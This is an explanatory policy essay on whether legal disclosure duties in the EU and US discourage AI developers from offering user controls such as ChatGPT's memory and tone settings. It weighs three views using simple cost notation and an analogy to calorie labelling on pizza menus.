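# Do disclosure duties discourage AI developers from offering user steerability?

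## User steerability, disclosure duties and how one could affect the other

User steerability is how much a user can change an AI system's behavior through settings, written instructions or stored preferences. A disclosure duty is a legal duty to tell users, buyers or regulators how a system works, what options it has or what risks it carries. Some laws attach extra duties to a service once its provider lets users adjust it. If complying with those duties costs enough, a provider might prefer to offer an assistant that behaves the same way for everyone, and a rule meant to inform users would then reduce their control.

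Suppose a developer sells a chat assistant with no settings. Its product team wants to add a control for how warm the assistant sounds and a memory of past chats, and asks the company's lawyers what new legal duties each would create. OpenAI's ChatGPT has both features. OpenAI introduced the warmth control in December 2025, when some users were complaining about the tone of a new model, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). Users can set it to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows its effect on a request for job interview tips. The warmer answer opens with "You've got this" and the cooler one starts with researching the company, but both have the same length and content.

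Memory can use much more of the user's personal information. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT selects what is relevant to each answer. Users can correct or delete what it has kept, or switch the feature off.

### Four kinds of steerability

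The lawyers will give different answers for the two features because users steer them differently. The warmth control is an instruction-based setting, where the user says what they want and the system tries to comply. Memory is data-based personalisation, where the system adapts its answers to what it has stored or inferred about the user, whether or not the user asked for anything.

Users can also steer by choosing a ranking or feed, as when they sort Reddit posts by newest or by votes. Chatbots seldom offer such a menu, though a chatbot that searches the web does select and rank sources. Finally, a switch may let users relax a limit on content, as Google's SafeSearch setting does for explicit search results.

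A user's instruction can also become personal data. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), a brief for the US non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, describes a user who asks Meta AI for breakfast ideas, gets a suggestion for an omelette, and replies that they are vegan. Meta AI can store that fact and use it for later recipes. The reply was an instruction when the user typed it, and it became personal data when the system stored it. A custom instruction that mentions an illness also becomes personal data when the system stores it.

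Berrick and Gray distinguish personalisation, meaning adaptation to an individual's preferences, behaviour, history or context, from personality, meaning human-like traits such as tone or a backstory. A warmth control involves both, since it lets a user's preference change a personality trait. The distinction is still useful because it roughly predicts which law applies. In the United States, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, personalisation with user data brings in privacy and data protection law, while human-like traits tend to bring in tort law, consumer protection law and the new state chatbot laws.

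No chat assistant is completely fixed, either. Berrick and Gray point out that every language model tailors its output to the prompt, so a user can always type "be brief". For the legal question, a fixed assistant is one without lasting controls or lasting memory.

### The laws involved

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply only to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which it calls very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a VLOSE on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot in that class.

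The EU AI Act regulates AI systems across the economy. Since 2 August 2026 it has required providers to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, and it also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data. A company must have a legal ground for using such data, tell people what it does with the data, and answer requests to see, correct or erase it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

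*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 US states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. Several of these laws single out companion chatbots, roughly those able or designed to sustain a social relationship with the user. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human, to have a protocol for mental health crises and to protect minors (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and found that their definitions of a chatbot varied widely, so the same assistant may be covered by one state's law but not another's.

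### Five ways a law can bear on an option

A general disclosure duty binds the provider whatever options it offers. Under the AI Act's rule on interactive systems, for example, a provider must give users the same notice that they are dealing with an AI, however many settings its product has. The rule is still demanding. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the Commission's guidelines reject notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, and treat a generic reference to an "assistant" as not enough by itself. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

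A conditional duty applies only if the provider offers a certain feature. Under Article 27 of the DSA, in the text from the Council of the European Union, platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems (the software that selects or ranks what a user sees) and "any options" users have to change them. A platform that offers no such options has none to explain. Memory features also bring conditional duties. The Future of Privacy Forum expects people's rights over their data under privacy laws to cover stored memories as well as chat transcripts, and notes that sensitive details, such as a health condition, may require the user's opt-in consent. Telling users what the system has stored about them is a disclosure duty, but deleting it on request is a separate obligation.

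A status trigger is a feature or fact that moves a whole product into a stricter legal class. In Washington's companion law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the trigger is a "sustained human-like relationship with a user", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). Warmth and memory could plausibly both affect whether a product meets that description. A new status brings several duties at once. In New York, for example, the operator of an AI companion must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, and must remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours of sustained use. Some status triggers are unrelated to the options a product offers. ChatGPT became a very large online search engine (VLOSE) because it qualifies as a search engine and declared enough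 users, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). Removing the warmth control would have changed neither fact.

Law can also encourage steerability through a choice mandate, which obliges a provider to offer an option. The standard example is Article 38 of the DSA, which requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

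Finally, liability for harm is decided after an injury, when a court rules on whether the provider is liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the plaintiff sued over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had formed a romantic attachment to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, did not stop the claims from proceeding, but it let the defendants raise that defence again later. Providers have to guess whether a court will see a design that users can steer as more dangerous or more responsible.

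Of these rules, only general disclosure duties and conditional duties that require an explanation, a notice or a warning are disclosure law in the proper sense. A status trigger is not itself a duty, but the duties it activates usually include some disclosure. Choice mandates and liability often come up in the same debates, but they work differently. The closest of these to a disclosure duty is a claim for failure to warn, which penalises a missing disclosure without having specified it in advance.

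Outright prohibitions are separate from all five. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, and the ban is scheduled to start on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A provider planning a setting that lets users relax content limits must comply with the ban regardless of what it discloses.

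### What counts as discouragement

It is hard to show that regulation discourages a feature, but two conditions make the claim testable. The disclosure duty must make the steerable version of a product cost more than the fixed version, and the provider must respond to that extra cost by withholding, delaying, narrowing or hiding steerability.

A little notation helps with the cost condition. Let *C*<sub>s</sub> be the legal cost of the version with the option and *C*<sub>f</sub> the legal cost of the version without it. The legal surcharge on steerability is the difference:

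*S* = *C*<sub>s</sub> − *C*<sub>f</sub>

A general disclosure duty adds the same amount, *K*, to the cost of both versions, so the surcharge is (*C*<sub>s</sub> + *K*) − (*C*<sub>f</sub> + *K*), which is still *S*. A duty that costs the same either way therefore does not discourage steerability, however burdensome it is. It may drive a company out of a market, but the company then withdraws the fixed assistant as well as the steerable one. A small firm has only so many lawyers, and a heavy general duty uses up hours they would have spent clearing new options, but this affects every new feature, including those that give users no control.

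The surcharge can also be negative. A choice mandate makes the version without the option unlawful, so its expected fines count towards *C*<sub>f</sub>.

A positive surcharge *S* is little evidence by itself that disclosure duties discourage a provider from offering an option. If the option brings the provider a benefit *B* and costs *D* to build and run, a provider that weighs only these things will add it whenever *B* is greater than *D* + *S*. For chat assistants, *B* may be large. Berrick and Gray think providers are building personalisation mainly because users want it, but also to get longer sessions and more paying customers. The same brief mentions that one part of *D*, the cost of keeping long conversation histories available to a model, may limit how far personalisation goes. A provider that trims its memory feature for that reason is not responding to a law, even if one came in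 that month.

A provider could respond to disclosure duties in several ways, and researchers who looked only for missing features would overlook most of them. The provider might never release a steerability option, or release it in Europe a year after the United States. It might give users fewer settings to choose from, or restrict the option to paying adults. It might also put the option in a menu that few people open.

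OpenAI's treatment of memory in workplaces is weak evidence about disclosure duties, though it is decent evidence that legal status can shape a default. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, and in Enterprise accounts with a regulated workspace, OpenAI leaves its "improved memory" off unless an administrator makes it available. It warns customers that their business associate agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires for handling patient data, does not cover the feature, and that they should not enter protected health information while using it. This narrows user steerability, and the pattern suggests that law had something to do with it. But OpenAI does not give its reason, and the rules in question mainly govern the handling of health data.

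As a first answer for the lawyers in the opening example, neither memory nor the warmth control affects the notice that users are dealing with an AI, which the company must already give. Memory certainly adds to *S*, but only through the extra work for inferred and summarised memories, because a company that stores chat transcripts already owes its European users information, access and erasure under the GDPR. The warmth control adds almost no new data, so its contribution to *S* is close to zero unless a warmer tone helps bring the assistant under some state's definition of a companion chatbot. In that case, the company takes on all the companion duties at once.

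## Three views on whether the duties discourage steerability

The lawyers' answer matters to users only if it changes what the company builds. Since a provider adds an option when the benefit *B* exceeds the product cost *D* plus the legal surcharge *S*, a positive surcharge changes the decision only for options in this band:

*D* < *B* ≤ *D* + *S*

An option in the band would be profitable if it required no legal work, but it does not earn enough to cover that work as well. If *S* is negative, because the law penalises the fixed version, the band is *D* + *S* < *B* ≤ *D*, and the provider adds options it would otherwise skip.

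Disagreements about disclosure duties are mostly about the size and sign of *S* and how many options fall in these bands. On one view, *S* is large enough to stop developers from offering many options. On another, it is often negative. On a third, it is usually small compared with the gap between *B* and *D*, so almost no options fall in the bands. No one has argued any of the three views in full for AI assistants. Each is assembled from partial statements, many of which concern social media feeds or child safety bills rather than chatbot settings.

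### View one: the duties discourage options

Trade associations and a law firm have stated most parts of this argument separately.

1. A provider that offers an option has to explain it, keep the explanation accurate as the product changes, and defend both if a regulator or a user objects.
2. Some options also move the product into a stricter legal class, whose duties may have little to do with the option itself.
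3. Careful work does not fully protect the provider, since a single failure can be enough for a penalty or a lawsuit.
4. A fixed product avoids most of these costs, and a provider seldom breaks the law by leaving an option out.
5. Many options are worth less to the provider than the legal costs they add.
6. Therefore, disclosure duties leave users with fewer options than they would otherwise have.

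The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), which represents technology firms, comes closest to a general statement of the reasoning behind view one. In an August letter to a US Senate committee, it opposed three child safety bills, one of which contains a duty of care towards minors. CCIA argued that a company building safety features will probably have to collect data on users' ages, which increases its liability, while a company that builds none avoids that increase. It wrote that "Legislation should reward investments in online safety rather than deter them." View one applies the same reasoning to settings. The reasoning fits memory better than a tone control, because a tone control gives the provider almost no new data.

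The second premise has the most support. In September 2025 California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 243, the state's companion chatbot bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025), warned that a website chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and greets users personally might count as a companion. It advised companies to consider "limiting chatbot functionality" or to document clearly that the chatbot's main purpose is customer service or technical support. View one predicts the first response, but companies that chose the second could keep the features. Law firms also use client alerts to attract business, which gives them a reason to emphasize compliance burdens.

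CCIA had made a similar complaint a month earlier about AB 1064, a stricter Californian bill that the governor later vetoed. According to CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), a technical support chatbot that looked up a customer's last conversation to give better help would meet the part of the bill's definition about sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. NetChoice, another trade association, objected to an Illinois bill, SB 316, because it defines an AI companion by retained user information and personalised interactions. All three objections concern personalisation based on user data, and none mentions a menu of tones.

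The clearest source for the third premise is TechNet's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), a letter opposing a bill to tighten SB 243. The bill would have replaced a duty to take reasonable measures with a duty to "prevent" prohibited material. TechNet, whose members are technology companies, argued that one failure could then make a company liable whatever safeguards it had, and that careful companies would fare no better than careless ones. CCIA (2026) also warned Maine's legislators in February that civil penalties and private lawsuits could discourage companies from offering AI services, though this prediction concerns whole services rather than the options within them.

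The first premise, about the work of explaining, has little support. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to a duty to assess "a specific product feature" every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later chatbot bill. But a risk assessment takes much more work than an explanation.

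Better evidence comes from lending. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it used. In *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) reports that these rules make lenders more cautious about algorithms and may lead them to favour models that are easier to interpret. If a duty to explain can push a lender towards a simpler model, it might push an AI developer towards a simpler product. The comparison is imperfect because a lender owes the explanation whichever model it uses and cannot escape the duty by offering customers less. The rules also created a market for tools that help lenders comply, so simplifying was not the only response.

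No one has quantified the fifth premise. The figures in CCIA's letter on AB 1064 estimate how much tax revenue California would lose, up to $40 billion a year in the worst case, if most practical uses of AI became illegal or nearly so in the state. They don't measure the cost of a setting.

The trade associations' own record on transparency fits view one poorly. *How The Digital Services Act Could Change What Europeans See Online*, published on CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project blog while the DSA was still a draft, welcomed transparency about recommender systems but opposed forcing platforms to offer users the choice of a version without profiling, partly because of high engineering costs. CCIA Europe (2025) later asked the EU to focus any new consumer rules on "increased transparency and user choice" and to avoid measures that limit what users can do.

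Something similar happened with SB 243, which relies largely on disclosure and safety protocols. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reports that several industry groups came to support it after winning concessions, and that the head of one, Chamber of Progress, called it "practical, targeted, and workable". TechNet still had concerns, and a coalition of startups, the American Innovators Network, asked for a veto, fearing speculative lawsuits. The groups may only have preferred the lighter of two bills. Still, they object mainly to lawsuits, vague definitions and restrictions, and seem fairly comfortable with disclosure.

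If view one is right, a provider facing a new conditional duty will withhold, delay or trim the options that trigger it, starting with those that earn least, but will keep offering them where the duty does not apply. Small companies should be the first to do this, since they have fewer users over whom to spread the legal costs. A provider adding such options in the affected market soon after the duty begins would count against the view. The best test would be an option that earns little and that no law requires, because a very profitable one could be worth offering even if the duty added a large cost.

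Olson (2025), in *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*, writes that some companies are starting to drop chatbots because users can get around their guardrails through conversation. A product without an open text box is less steerable, but this trend doesn't confirm that disclosure duties discourage steerability. The companies' worries, as Olson describes them, are liability and loss of control, and a company could have both without any disclosure law.

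### View two: the law as often requires or rewards options

European digital rights groups and scholars of platform regulation supply most of this argument.

1. Some laws oblige a provider to offer a choice, which makes the fixed version the unlawful one.
2. A law that requires only an explanation still helps, because people cannot make good use of a control they do not understand.
3. Rules against deceptive design make it risky to offer a control and then hide it.
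4. So a provider often has less to fear from a clear, well-explained control than from leaving it out.
5. Therefore, disclosure law and user steerability tend to grow together.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, has acted on the first premise by taking Meta to court over users' choice of feed. Panoptykon, a Polish group, worked on a prototype of better controls. The brief behind it, People vs Big Tech's *Prototyping User Empowerment*, proposes nine changes to social media interfaces, including controls over the signals a platform uses to fill a person's feed. The scholars Reviglio and Fabbri argue in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* that explanations have limited value unless users can also change the recommendations. At least one company, Mozilla, also takes this side. Its *Digital Fairness Act Consultation submission* (2025) predicts that a strong version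 of the EU's planned consumer law would "reinforce genuine user choice".

These writers mostly say what the law ought to achieve. None claims to have counted the rules that encourage options and those that discourage them, so the words "as often" add a claim they did not make.

Laws of the first kind exist, such as Article 38 of the DSA. Reviglio and Fabbri describe another, a Chinese law that requires platforms to let users select or deselect the interest tags the platform has inferred about them. On Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, users can also set how much each interest counts.

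California's SB 1119 applies directly to chatbots. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI among its supporters. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July would require a companion chatbot to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agrees to memory. It would also give parents control over memory and over how the chatbot interacts with the child. A provider with no memory feature could satisfy the memory rule by doing nothing, but the rule on interaction preferences seems to require a setting even in an otherwise fixed assistant. However, the parent holds this control, and the child has less than before.

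The second premise rests on what people say they are missing. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (Ruohonen, 2023) reports that 583 respondents to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on the DSA said they lacked sufficient information about why a platform had recommended something to them, while only 58 said they had at least some. Some wanted the information so they could block the recommendations. In an EU survey described by Freshfields, a law firm, 34% of participants said they had no way to opt out of personalisation, and about as many found it hard to understand or adjust their data preferences. Maximilian Gahntz and Claire Pershan, writing for Verfassungsblog, cite user research in which people preferred explanations that let them change the system directly.

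People who choose to answer a consultation probably have more complaints than most. A larger weakness is that this evidence concerns what users want, and does not show that a provider required to write an explanation will then build a control.

Reviglio and Fabbri found that the largest platforms often gave users little control over recommendations. In late 2024 Meta explained in detail which signals shaped its recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, but users could do little more than pick from a short list of reasons for disliking a post or filter out certain keywords. Reviglio and Fabbri attribute this to a "minimalist" reading of Article 27 of the DSA, under which a platform must make any options it has accessible but need not have any. That reading gives a fixed system a small advantage, because a platform with several options must explain them and also build an easily accessible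 way to switch between them at any time. So Article 27, which campaigners for user control rely on, contains the incentive described in view one.

The third premise has not yet been tested. In March 2026 EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, complained to the Belgian regulator that YouTube uses deceptive design to steer people towards its profiling-based recommendations. If regulators uphold complaints like this, hiding a mandatory option becomes expensive. But stricter rules on presentation also give services that have no duty to offer the option one more reason not to offer it.

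If view two is right, a provider facing a new disclosure duty will build or improve a control when it writes the explanation, and users will have the most options in places with the most disclosure laws. It would be evidence against this view if providers published explanations without adding controls, as Meta and TikTok largely did. It would be stronger evidence if providers removed controls to have less to explain, but Reviglio and Fabbri do not report this.

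### View three: other forces decide

The third argument is about how little a disclosure duty weighs in the decision.

1. A provider adds an option mainly when it expects the option to win or keep users.
2. It leaves out or hides options that would reduce the time people spend on the service or the data it collects from them.
3. Lawsuits, public anger and safety failures cause most of the sudden changes, and data protection law shapes memory features more than any duty to explain them.
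4. By comparison, explaining an option is cheap.
5. Therefore, a disclosure duty seldom changes which options a provider offers.

Several holders of view two also assert the second premise here. Reviglio and Fabbri write that letting users limit their data does not fit platforms' business incentives, which is probably why the largest platforms have not done it unprompted. People vs Big Tech expects heavy resistance from companies that earn money from attention, and Gahntz and Pershan say that platforms have "every commercial incentive" to hide the option to switch off profiling. The two views are compatible, because if commercial incentives work against user control, that is a reason to want a law that requires it.

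All of them are writing about feeds funded by advertising, and a chat assistant's incentives can be quite different. In March 2026 Anthropic gave free users of its assistant Claude a memory that carries over between conversations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026), the company was trying to keep a wave of new users, and OpenAI already offered memory on its free plan. Anthropic also made it easier to import chat histories from rival products. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, describes the same incentive more generally, with developers giving up privacy because they believe a chatbot with more information can do more. Commercial pressure seems to favour memory in assistants, though it works against some controls in feeds. It may do less to encourage a setting that gives the provider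 no data.

User demand is harder to judge than either side suggests. In a survey commissioned by CCIA (2025), over 70% of Europeans considered personalised services useful, and only 24% opposed the use of their data for them. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 58% of respondents to the Commission's consultation on its planned consumer law wanted addictive features off by default for everyone, with the choice left to the user. The question counted content personalisation as an addictive feature. A trade association paid for the survey, and the consultation's participants selected themselves. The two results are compatible, because someone can find personalisation useful and still want a switch for it, and together they suggest a demand for options.

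For the third premise, the Assembly committee's analysis lists changes that companies made in response to lawsuits and growing concern about children. Character.AI, the defendant in *Garcia*, announced a ban on users under 18. OpenAI, which faced a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, announced in September 2025 that parents would be able to link their accounts to a teenager's and switch off features, including memory. That announcement came about six weeks before SB 243 became law and a year before SB 1119, so neither law was yet in force. But both companies knew that legislators were working on the subject, and they may have hoped to make the eventual legislation less strict.

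Supporters of view one could also claim such cases, since TechNet's main complaint is about lawsuits. Which view a case supports depends on what the lawsuit is about. If a provider drops an option because a court might hold it liable for failing to explain or warn, a duty very close to disclosure has discouraged the option. If the provider fears liability for a dangerous design, the case belongs to view three, because explaining the option would neither create nor remove the problem.

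The argument goes too far if it means that law hardly matters. Reviglio and Fabbri doubt how useful a feed without personalisation is, but they report that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all let users choose one, as Article 38 requires. The companies offered this despite the incentives in the second premise. The narrower claim that a duty merely to explain has little effect could still be true, but no one has measured the cost of explaining a chatbot setting well enough to confirm it.

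If view three is right, a provider facing a new duty will rewrite its help pages and otherwise keep to its plans. It will change the options it offers users in response to rivals' launches, user complaints or lawsuits. The strongest evidence against this view would be a provider withdrawing or withholding an option in one jurisdiction when a disclosure duty begins there, while offering it everywhere else, if neither data protection law nor the local market explained the difference.

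### Where the views part

The three arguments conflict on five points.

1. Does the work grow with each option? View one needs a real cost for every added setting. If one paragraph on a help page can cover twenty tones of voice, the cost comes only from options that use data in a new way.
2. Does the law also demand choice? No one denies that Article 38 exists. The open question is how many rules of this kind apply to AI assistants, and whether any of them cover instruction-based settings.
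3. Does giving users a choice move liability? The trade associations assume that an added feature means added exposure. A court might instead treat the user's own decision as a reason to hold the provider less responsible, and then *S* would fall.
4. Do features change a product's legal status? Crowell & Moring and CCIA think that memory can. The Assembly committee's staff, however, say that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can already be companion chatbots, citing their emotional language and flattery as well as their recall of past chats. If so, a provider of such an assistant gains little by refusing one more setting, and it would have to remove a good deal to get out of the class.
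5. What have providers done? Most of the evidence for view one consists of warnings that companies and their lawyers issued before a law took effect, often in order to stop it. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 points the other way, but it had already announced some of the controls that the law requires, so the law may have cost it less than it will cost a competitor starting from nothing. The dates and places of actual releases are better evidence than either.

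## Does each added setting add explanation work?

View one requires explanation work to grow with each added setting. Article 27 of the DSA is a good place to look for that growth, because few other disclosure duties mention users' options. It deals with ranking on online platforms, so it is relevant to chat assistants only by analogy.

### Article 27 of the DSA, clause by clause

Prighter's *Recommender system transparency* reproduces the article's three paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires platforms to explain the parameters and options in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Paragraph 2 requires the explanation to cover at least why the platform suggests certain information, which criteria matter most, and why they are weighted as they are.

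Paragraph 3 requires a control for switching between options, but only "where several options are available" for a system that ranks what users see. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking happens. This requirement came up when Bits of Freedom took Meta to court in Amsterdam.

Every platform that runs a recommender system has to explain its parameters, even if it offers no options. Paragraph 3 applies only when there are several options. This is the textual basis for the "minimalist" reading. Article 38 supports that reading, since the same legislature wrote there that the largest services "shall provide at least one option".

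Reviglio and Fabbri count the lack of real controls on Instagram and TikTok as a failure to respect paragraph 3. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which presupposes that options are already available. They have a stronger case for a smaller complaint, that both companies may breach paragraph 1 by linking to their explanations from the terms and conditions instead of including them there. In late 2024, they saw no sign of Commission guidance that would settle how to read the article.

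Reviglio and Fabbri also draw the inference that view one depends on. In *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, they point out that platforms below the largest class owe users a control only if their terms list more than one option. They predict that such platforms would "arguably not search for additional compliance burdens voluntarily", but they name no platform that dropped an option for this reason.

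How large is the burden? Let *a* be the cost of describing one option and *F* the cost of the control that paragraph 3 requires. A platform with *n* options then has extra legal work of roughly

*E*(0) = 0, *E*(1) = *a*, and *E*(*n*) = *an* + *F* for *n* ≥ 2.

The work jumps when a platform goes from one option to several or, if the default ranking counts as an option, when it adds the first alternative. After that, each new option adds another *a*, perhaps a sentence or two. So Article 27 could discourage a platform from offering any choice of rankings, but it would hardly discourage one that already offers three from adding a fourth.

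Even *F* is smaller than it looks, because a platform that adds a choice of rankings has to build some way of choosing anyway. The law adds only the work of putting the switch beside the feed instead of deep in the settings, which is probably minor. The commercial effect may be larger, because more people will find the switch and some of them will turn off the ranking that keeps them scrolling, though a company that wants its users to have the option loses nothing by this.

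Article 19 of the DSA exempts micro and small enterprises, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover, from Article 27 and neighbouring articles. These platforms can add any number of feed options without having to provide the explanation Article 27 requires, even though view one predicts that small companies will be discouraged first.

The article probably does not apply directly to ChatGPT. It covers online platforms, but the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, and a tone setting does not select or rank information anyway. ChatGPT's style menu is still a convenient test of how explanation work would grow with each added setting if a legislature wrote a similar duty for assistants.

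### Counting ChatGPT's style settings

The menu has one control for base style and four for what OpenAI calls characteristics: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. OpenAI's help page on personalities lists seven base styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026), a consumer guide from October, lists the same seven. Each characteristic has three levels, so the four together allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. With the seven base styles, that makes 7 × 81 = 567 ways to set the menu.

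ChatGPT used to offer more combinations of settings. Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now* describes a menu of eight styles, which would give 648 combinations. OpenAI retired one of those styles, Nerdy, in March 2026.

Nobody needs 567 explanations, because the settings can be explained one at a time. Seven styles and four characteristics with three levels each need 7 + 12 = 19 entries. In general, if a menu has *m* controls and control *i* has *k*<sub>*i*</sub> levels, the combinations grow as the product of the levels and the entries grow as their sum:

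combinations = *k*<sub>1</sub> × *k*<sub>2</sub> × … × *k*<sub>*m*</sub>, entries = *k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub> + … + *k*<sub>*m*</sub>

A fifth characteristic with three levels would triple the combinations to 1,701 and raise the entries from 19 to 22. Retiring Nerdy removed 81 combinations and one entry.

OpenAI explains the menu in much this way. For each characteristic, it gives a line or two on More and on Less, with an example, and notes once that Default resets the control. It explains the base styles more fully, with a description, a list of what to expect and some suggested uses for each. It also shows how all seven styles would answer the same nine prompts, for a total of 63 sample answers. Neither the DSA nor the AI Act requires these samples, and OpenAI presumably wrote them because they help people choose. A legal duty to describe the same menu would add little to what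 the company already does.

The sum works only if the settings act independently, and they do not fully do so. OpenAI describes Candid as direct and encouraging. Komando advises people who want criticism at work to choose Candid and set all four characteristics to Less, but it is unclear how much encouragement remains when warmth is that low. OpenAI's help pages do not describe that combination. A provider that had to explain every pair of choices from two different controls would need 138 entries: 84 for a base style with a level of some characteristic (7 × 12) and 54 for two characteristics together (6 pairs of controls, with 9 combinations each).

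The amount of explanation work therefore depends on how much precision a law requires. Explaining each setting on its own takes 19 entries, explaining pairs takes 138, and explaining every combination takes 567. Article 27 requires the main parameters and the most significant criteria, which is close to the least demanding level.

Providers also have to keep the entries accurate. Engadget dates three of the base styles to about November 2025 and the characteristics to December, and Nerdy was removed in March, so the menu changed three times in roughly five months. Over a similar period OpenAI moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, and a new model can follow an old setting differently. A loose description such as "warm and chatty" will usually still be accurate after a model change, but sample answers may not be. If a law required accurate samples, the provider would have to regenerate and check all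 63 with each new model. Each setting would then add real work, though still a modest amount compared with the work of releasing a model.

### Thirty-four million pizzas

American pizza chains raised the problem of combinations long before chatbots offered settings. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires restaurant chains with at least 20 locations to print calories on their menus. Domino's and the American Pizza Community, a trade group, objected that customers could order about 34 million different pizzas. But the Act did not require a separate label for each one. It names pizza among the foods that come in many combinations and lets the regulator use ranges, averages or other methods for them.

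Under the Food and Drug Administration's rule, which chains have had to follow since May 2018, the seller states the calories in the basic pizza and the calories each listed topping adds. With two sizes and 20 toppings, a customer can order more than two million different pizzas (2 × 2<sup>20</sup>), but the menu needs at most 42 figures, two for the plain pizzas and 40 for the toppings.

When a menu lists an item once but the item comes in several versions, the seller gives both figures if there are two versions and a range if there are three or more. The seller doesn't need to give a figure for custom orders, which the rule defines as orders that change the kitchen's usual preparation of a standard item, such as a club sandwich without the bacon.

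The regulator also had to deal with settings that interact. Some pizzerias use less of each topping when a customer orders several, so adding up the listed calories would overstate the total. The rule requires these pizzerias to list the calories each topping adds to a one-topping pizza and to state that basis. OpenAI similarly gives a general warning that a saved memory can override or weaken a chosen style.

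The comparison has limits because calories can be measured and added up, while warmth has no unit. A style is therefore easier to describe than a pizza, since a vague description is hard to get wrong, but the description is also less useful to the reader.

The chains kept objecting after the regulator had dealt with the combinations. A bill to loosen the rule passed the House of Representatives in 2016 and again in 2018, but never became law. Customers can still choose their own toppings. That counts only slightly against view one, because choosing toppings is most of the point of ordering a pizza, so no plausible labelling cost would have outweighed the value of offering the choice.

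### Instructions in the user's own words

A text box has no list of levels to add up. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions, which the system applies across conversations, and nobody could describe the effect of every sentence they might type. The provider can describe how the system treats instructions in general. OpenAI's help page on personalities does this for styles:

- A change of style applies to all chats, including existing ones.
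- It does not alter what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows.
- It does not govern everything ChatGPT writes for the user. An email draft or a piece of code follows the request and its context.
- Saved memories can override it, and instructions in the conversation can adjust or obscure it.

These are statements about scope and priority, and a provider can write the same kind of statement about custom instructions. Their length does not depend on how many different instructions people write. Under a duty like Article 27, a platform could plausibly describe a text box that influences its recommendations as a single option. If so, the most flexible control would also be among the easiest to explain, and the duty would push a provider from long menus towards free text rather than towards a fixed product.

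Explaining what an instruction will do is much harder. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models human-written texts on contested topics, asked them to draft or improve social media posts, and explicitly told them to preserve the original's voice and meaning. They scored each text before and after, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models often shifted the opinion anyway. When improving posts, Google's Gemma 3 12B moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The main analysis left out posts that the model had pushed to the other side, so these were shifts of degree. Even so, if a help page promised that ChatGPT or any other assistant would keep your meaning when asked, that promise would need testing before anyone could rely on it.

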